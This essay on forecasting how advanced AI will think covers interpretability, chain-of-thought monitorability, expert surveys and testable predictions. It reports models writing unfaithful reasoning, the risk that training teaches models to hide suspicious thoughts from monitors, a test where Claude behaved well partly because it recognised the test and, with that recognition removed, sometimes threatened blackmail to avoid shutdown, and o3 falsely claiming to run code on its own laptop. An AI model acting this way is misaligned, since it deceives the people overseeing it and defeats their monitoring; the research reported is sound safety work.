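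Gurnee and colleagues found that features outside the J-space, the part of Claude's activity that it can put into words, were mostly about grammar and routine bookkeeping. This makes it less likely that the rest is full of profound ideas we can't grasp, but the categories came from people looking for something they could label.

### Reading a model's reasoning

The chain of thought is much easier to read than internal activity, because the model writes it in ordinary language. It can also be part of how the model reaches the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues removed Claude's most active J-space patterns, it did much worse on school mathematics problems if it had to answer straight away. Its performance dropped much less if it could write out its steps, presumably because the written steps held results it would otherwise have had to keep in the J-space.

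The steps a model writes out can describe its computation accurately on some problems but not on others. Anthropic reports that when Claude wrote out its steps for a problem involving the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When someone gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to it.

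People do this too, but it means we can't treat a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. A convincing argument shows that the model can produce such an argument, but we need other evidence to know whether it led to the answer.

A model's chain of thought can be useful even if it is unreliable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only what a model does and says. Models often write down what they are doing, and they might keep doing so because OpenAI, according to Pachocki, has tried to reward them for their results without rewarding or punishing what they write along the way. If training punished suspicious thoughts, a model might learn to leave them out of the text while still acting on them.

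In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on models' written reasoning, for three reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they don't write out any reasoning. He hopes that new training methods and monitors with access to models' internal activity will help.

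The third reason matters most for how models think. When a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, it does at least part of the work in a language we share. If it can solve the same problem silently, it might still use human concepts, as Claude did with the spider, or it might use something like Llama's circles. We can't tell which from Pachocki's report on what the models can do, so we would have to look inside them.

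Researchers have already used internal activity to check a model's behaviour. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. It never tried blackmail, but the words "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its J-space as it read them. Anthropic reports that when the researchers removed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. The alteration could have had other effects, but the result suggests that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The researchers could find this out because the model's suspicion corresponded to ordinary English words, and the J-lens might have missed a suspicion that didn't.

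## How to forecast the way advanced AI will think

Researchers can alter the activity inside Claude, but they can't yet do that with whatever replaces it in 2030. We therefore have to forecast how later systems will think, and many earlier forecasts about computers failed.

### What a poor record implies

Suppose some forecasters say they are 90% sure of each of 100 claims, and 60 of the claims come true. The next time they are 90% sure of something, we should give it a probability of about 60%. It would make sense to believe the opposite only if more than half of their claims had failed.

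Claims about how a machine will think also usually have more than one alternative. Suppose you give a 70% chance that advanced AI will mostly use the methods people use, 20% that it will use unfamiliar methods we can understand, and 10% that it will use methods we can't. You then learn that people who were 70% sure of similar claims were right half the time. If you lower your 70% to 50% and keep the other two possibilities in the same ratio, they rise to 33% and 17%. You are less sure, but you still think AI is most likely to use human methods.

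Predictions about how AI would think have been wrong in both directions. Hofstadter expected a world-class chess program to be much more like a person than Deep Blue was. Researchers who studied how Claude writes rhymes expected it to be less like a person than it turned out to be. People can cite whichever mistake supports their view that AI will be alien or familiar, but together the two are a reason to allow for more possibilities on both sides.

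How much we correct a forecast should also depend on who made it. Muehlhauser wrote his history partly to assess the argument that today's AI forecasts are probably too optimistic because AI has been over-hyped before. He found that the hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. When interest revived in the early 1980s, some older researchers warned their younger colleagues against claiming too much. A discount that would have suited Simon's forecasts in 1957 could be much too large for forecasts by researchers who have long known that his were too optimistic.

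### Claims that someone can check

Given how poor the record is, it's reasonable to think a forecast like "advanced AI will have an alien mind" is a waste of time, because it doesn't specify what kind of machine it is about or what would count as alien. But a claim about what a known training method will produce is much narrower, and someone can often check it within months.

McCoy and colleagues made a claim of this kind. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text would make more mistakes when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text. They found this effect when GPT-4 tried to decode ciphers, and a weaker version in o1, a later model that OpenAI trained differently.

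The persona selection model can also be tested. If the Assistant is a character the model has learned about, then teaching the model new facts about that character should change how the model behaves. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and others trained a model on many rewordings of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. This result was already known when Marks and colleagues cited it, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would be, but anyone can now use the same reasoning to predict the results of new experiments.

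Karpathy thinks that people who understand what shapes language models will predict their behavior better than people who think of them as animals. He doesn't test this, but a test would be easy. On his account, a model's strengths depend heavily on which tasks its training covered. One forecaster would see a list of the training tasks, another would see only how hard each task is for people, and both would predict where the next model will improve most.

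Narrow claims may stop applying when the training method changes, and we can't always predict this from a steady trend in performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that specific abilities can appear suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step, which changed the method they used as well as their accuracy. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

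### What experts have said about the character of future AI

Most surveys of AI researchers focus on when machines will reach some level of ability. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers since 2016, and in October 2023 it added several questions about what future systems will be like. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

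For each of 11 traits, between 649 and 667 of them rated how likely it was that at least some of the leading AI systems in 2043 would have it. The results for five of the traits bear on how machines will think or what they will aim at:

| Trait | Answers |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely |
| Be able to talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% said likely or very likely |
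| Frequently behave in ways that surprise people | 69.1% said likely or very likely |
| Can be trusted to explain their actions accurately | Median answer was an even chance (40–60%) |
| Take actions to attain power | Median answer was below an even chance |

The 82.3% figure is the share of respondents who thought it at least likely that some AI systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, not the probability that AI will do so. The words "at least some" also make a high answer easier to give. If there were 20 leading systems and each independently had a 10% chance of having a trait, the chance that at least one had it would be 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 88%.

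The respondents may also have been describing machines that already existed. AlphaGo had surprised observers with move 37 seven years earlier. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which AI systems surprised the researchers who built or studied them, mostly during research on something else. The collection shows that surprises happen with many kinds of learning system, but we can't use it to estimate how often they happen, because nobody collects the cases where a system did what its builders expected.

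Surprising behaviour doesn't show that a system thinks differently from people. A gifted chess player surprises people too, and Deep Blue surprised Kasparov with a random move that involved no thought. Two systems could also both talk like experts while using different methods. The researchers' answers are therefore compatible with either view of how AI will think.

AI Impacts also asked 912 researchers whether, for typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". AI Impacts explained that this meant the AI correctly describing its internal decision-making in a way people can understand, whether or not the decision was right. 20% gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning a 10–40% chance.

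The researchers seem more hopeful about 2043, for which their median estimate was an even chance of accurate explanations. But the 2043 question was about at least some systems and the 2028 question was about typical ones, so the wording could explain part of the difference. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 suggests that the doubts about 2028 were reasonable. People often fail the same test, though, so a machine that couldn't give its true reasons would be like us in that respect.

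Another reason not to rely heavily on the answers is that only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part. In the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates, but those who took part may still differ from others in their group. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may also include too many researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

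Small changes in a question can also change the answers a lot. Researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task. Those who gave dates for set probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for set dates put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues take such differences as evidence that even the average answers are not an accurate guide. Questions about traits could be just as sensitive, since they use vaguer words.

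AI Impacts published the results of another survey round in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers in December 2024 and about 10% replied. After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, it says, 1,580 remained. Neither Portfolio nor AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives results for the 11 traits or the question about true reasons, so it is unclear whether this round repeated those questions.

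The closest result Portfolio reports to a forecast about AI's goals is that 46% of respondents thought a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. But people can be very concerned about something they consider unlikely. The respondents also answered before developers greatly increased post-training in 2025. They probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents.

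*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey of researchers and the public on whether AI systems could have experiences, which is a separate question from how they think. So there is little direct evidence of what methods and concepts experts expect advanced AI to use. A survey asking experts to predict particular measurements would help.

### Making a forecast testable

To test a forecast about how AI will think, we need to know in what respect it says the AI will resemble people, how developers will have trained the system, when someone will check, and what they will measure. "AI will think like us" specifies none of these. A better forecast would be:

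> At the end of 2029, the best language model will match people's average judgements about blame, beliefs and physical events with an *R*² of at least 0.84 on text-based psychology experiments published after its training ended.

New people reached 0.84 when Wu and colleagues repeated 15 experiments, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Using only new experiments means the model can't have read the results.

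The forecast is about the model's judgements, so it could come true even if the model's methods were very strange. Testing the methods requires a different measurement, such as whether changing an internal step changes the answer as it should. The forecaster should also decide in advance who will choose the experiments, because someone who chooses them after seeing the model's answers can get almost any result.

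The training method is the hardest part to specify. "Human text will still dominate training" could refer to the amount of computation or to the amount of information the model gets from each source. If a model gives every token in a 10,000-token article a probability of one half, each token supplies one bit of information, so the article supplies 10,000 bits. If the model instead writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and a checker marks the answer right or wrong, the mark supplies at most one bit. So reinforcement learning could use most of the computation while human text still supplied most of the information. Karpathy uses the second measure when he says that most of the "supervision bits" come from imitating human text.

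### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster decides to measure computation, and gives a 60% chance that predicting human text will still take up more than half of it in the best model of 2029. She thinks the model has a 70% chance of passing the test of human-like judgement if so, and a 20% chance if not. (These numbers are invented.) Her overall probability that it will pass is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 0.6 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.42 + 0.08 = 0.50.$$

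Her separate estimates are much more useful than this 50%, which by itself is no more informative than a coin toss. If she learns in 2028 that human text no longer dominates training, her forecast falls to 20%, even though she hasn't changed her mind about how training affects thinking.

Breaking up a forecast can also show what two people disagree about. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the 70% and the 20%, but Ana is 90% sure that human text will dominate and Ben gives it 10%. Ana's forecast is then 65% and Ben's is 25%. They disagree only about how companies will spend their computing budgets, but without the breakdown they might argue about the nature of minds instead.

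We can score the forecast with the penalty developers use in pretraining, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Does human text dominate? | Does the model pass? | Her probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 42% | 0.87 |
| Yes | No | 18% | 1.71 |
| No | Yes | 8% | 2.53 |
| No | No | 32% | 1.14 |

Someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome 25% would get a penalty of 1.39 whatever happened. The forecaster does better if human text dominates and the model passes, or if neither happens. If we scored only her overall 50%, she would get 0.69 either way, so we would learn nothing about her skill.

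We still couldn't learn much from one result. If her probabilities are exactly right, her average penalty will be 1.24, only a little better than the 1.39 of the person who knows nothing, and she will do worse than that person about a quarter of the time. To judge her fairly, we would need many forecasts about different models and different ways they might resemble people.

The poor record of earlier predictions affects her separate estimates more than her total. She might decide that people tend to be overconfident about what training does, and change her 70% to 60% and her 20% to 35%. Her total is still 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.50, but learning how developers trained the model would now make less difference to her forecast.

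### Will the likeness last?

The main disagreement about language models is whether they will keep whatever likeness to people they get from human text. Some expect they will, arguing that pretraining gives a model its concepts and later training mostly changes how it uses them. Others expect the likeness to fade as developers use more reinforcement learning and machine-written data, and as models do more of their reasoning without words.

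Some of the best evidence that concepts last comes from *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can fit one to a model that has only been pretrained, then apply it to the same model after post-training. Marks and colleagues report that the tools typically still work well, which suggests that post-training leaves most of the model's concepts in place. But several of the studies they cite are from 2024, before the large increase in post-training.

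There are also anecdotes about models with more of this later training. Marks and colleagues mention that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and to have copied a number wrongly because it had wrapped onto another line of the screen. Training that checks the model's answers seems unlikely to reward it for claiming to own a laptop, so o3 probably learned to do this from human writing. This shows that some human habits of speech survived the training, but not that o3 solves problems as a person would.

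The best behavioural evidence for fading comes from Binz and his collaborators, who found that post-training makes models' choices less like people's, and that the effect is larger in newer models. Pachocki reports that models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which also fits this view, though unwritten reasoning could still use human concepts.

These findings are consistent with each other. A model could keep our concept of blame and still learn to blame different people than we do. Anyone predicting whether AI will keep resembling people should therefore forecast its concepts, methods, errors and aims separately.

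### Observations that would separate the two views

Much of what people notice about new models doesn't help decide between these views, because both sides expect later models to talk fluently, get high scores and sometimes do surprising things. Marks and colleagues say that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or fictional character would count against their theory, but admit that this is often hard to judge. More useful tests would change one part of the training at a time.

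Researchers could test the effect of reinforcement learning by saving copies of a pretrained model at several points during that training. They would fit a sparse autoencoder to the original model and measure how much of each copy's activity it fails to account for. The autoencoder can't identify concepts that developed later, but new concepts should increase the unexplained share. The researchers would also need to give a comparison model the same amount of extra training on human text, because any long training might make the autoencoder fit less well.

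If pretraining sets the concepts, the unexplained part should soon level off at about the same amount in both models. If reinforcement learning replaces those concepts, the unexplained part should keep growing in the model trained with reinforcement learning and become larger than in the comparison model. It might also grow only when the model works on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and not when it judges how much blame a driver deserves, in which case each side would be right about some subjects.

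Silent reasoning needs a different test. Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answers by swapping one word for another in its internal activity, such as "ant" for "spider". Researchers could repeat these swaps in later models, using problems that earlier models could solve only by writing out the steps. If the likeness to human thinking lasts, the swaps should still work. If they work less often, the models may be reasoning with something other than words, or the tool may work less well on newer models. Repeating the original questions as well would help distinguish these explanations, since a worse tool should fail on both sets.

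Text written by AI models could preserve human concepts, because those models learned from people. But each new model trained on the last one's writing could also think a little less like people. If each generation kept 95% of the previous one's likeness to human thinking, the loss would be hard to notice at first, but only about 60% would be left after ten generations. Researchers could test this by training a series of small models, each on the previous one's writing, and comparing it with a series trained on the same amount of human text about the same subjects. A third series, with some new human text in every generation, would show whether developers could easily prevent the loss.

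| Test | If the likeness lasts | If it fades |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning on one model | Unexplained activity levels off | Unexplained activity keeps growing |
| Swapping words during silent reasoning | Works as often on new, harder problems | Works less often on them, but still works on old ones |
| Several generations of machine-written text | Judgements stay about as human-like | Judgements become less human-like each time |

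How much a result should change our minds depends on how strongly each side expected it. Suppose we think the likeness is equally likely to last or fade, and that unexplained activity has an 80% chance of levelling off if the likeness lasts but only a 30% chance if it fades. If the activity does level off, our confidence that the likeness will last should rise from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73%. But if people who expect the likeness to fade say they would have given levelling off a 50% chance, and people who expect it to last say 60%, the same result should raise our confidence to just 55%. Researchers should therefore ask both sides for these numbers before running the experiment.
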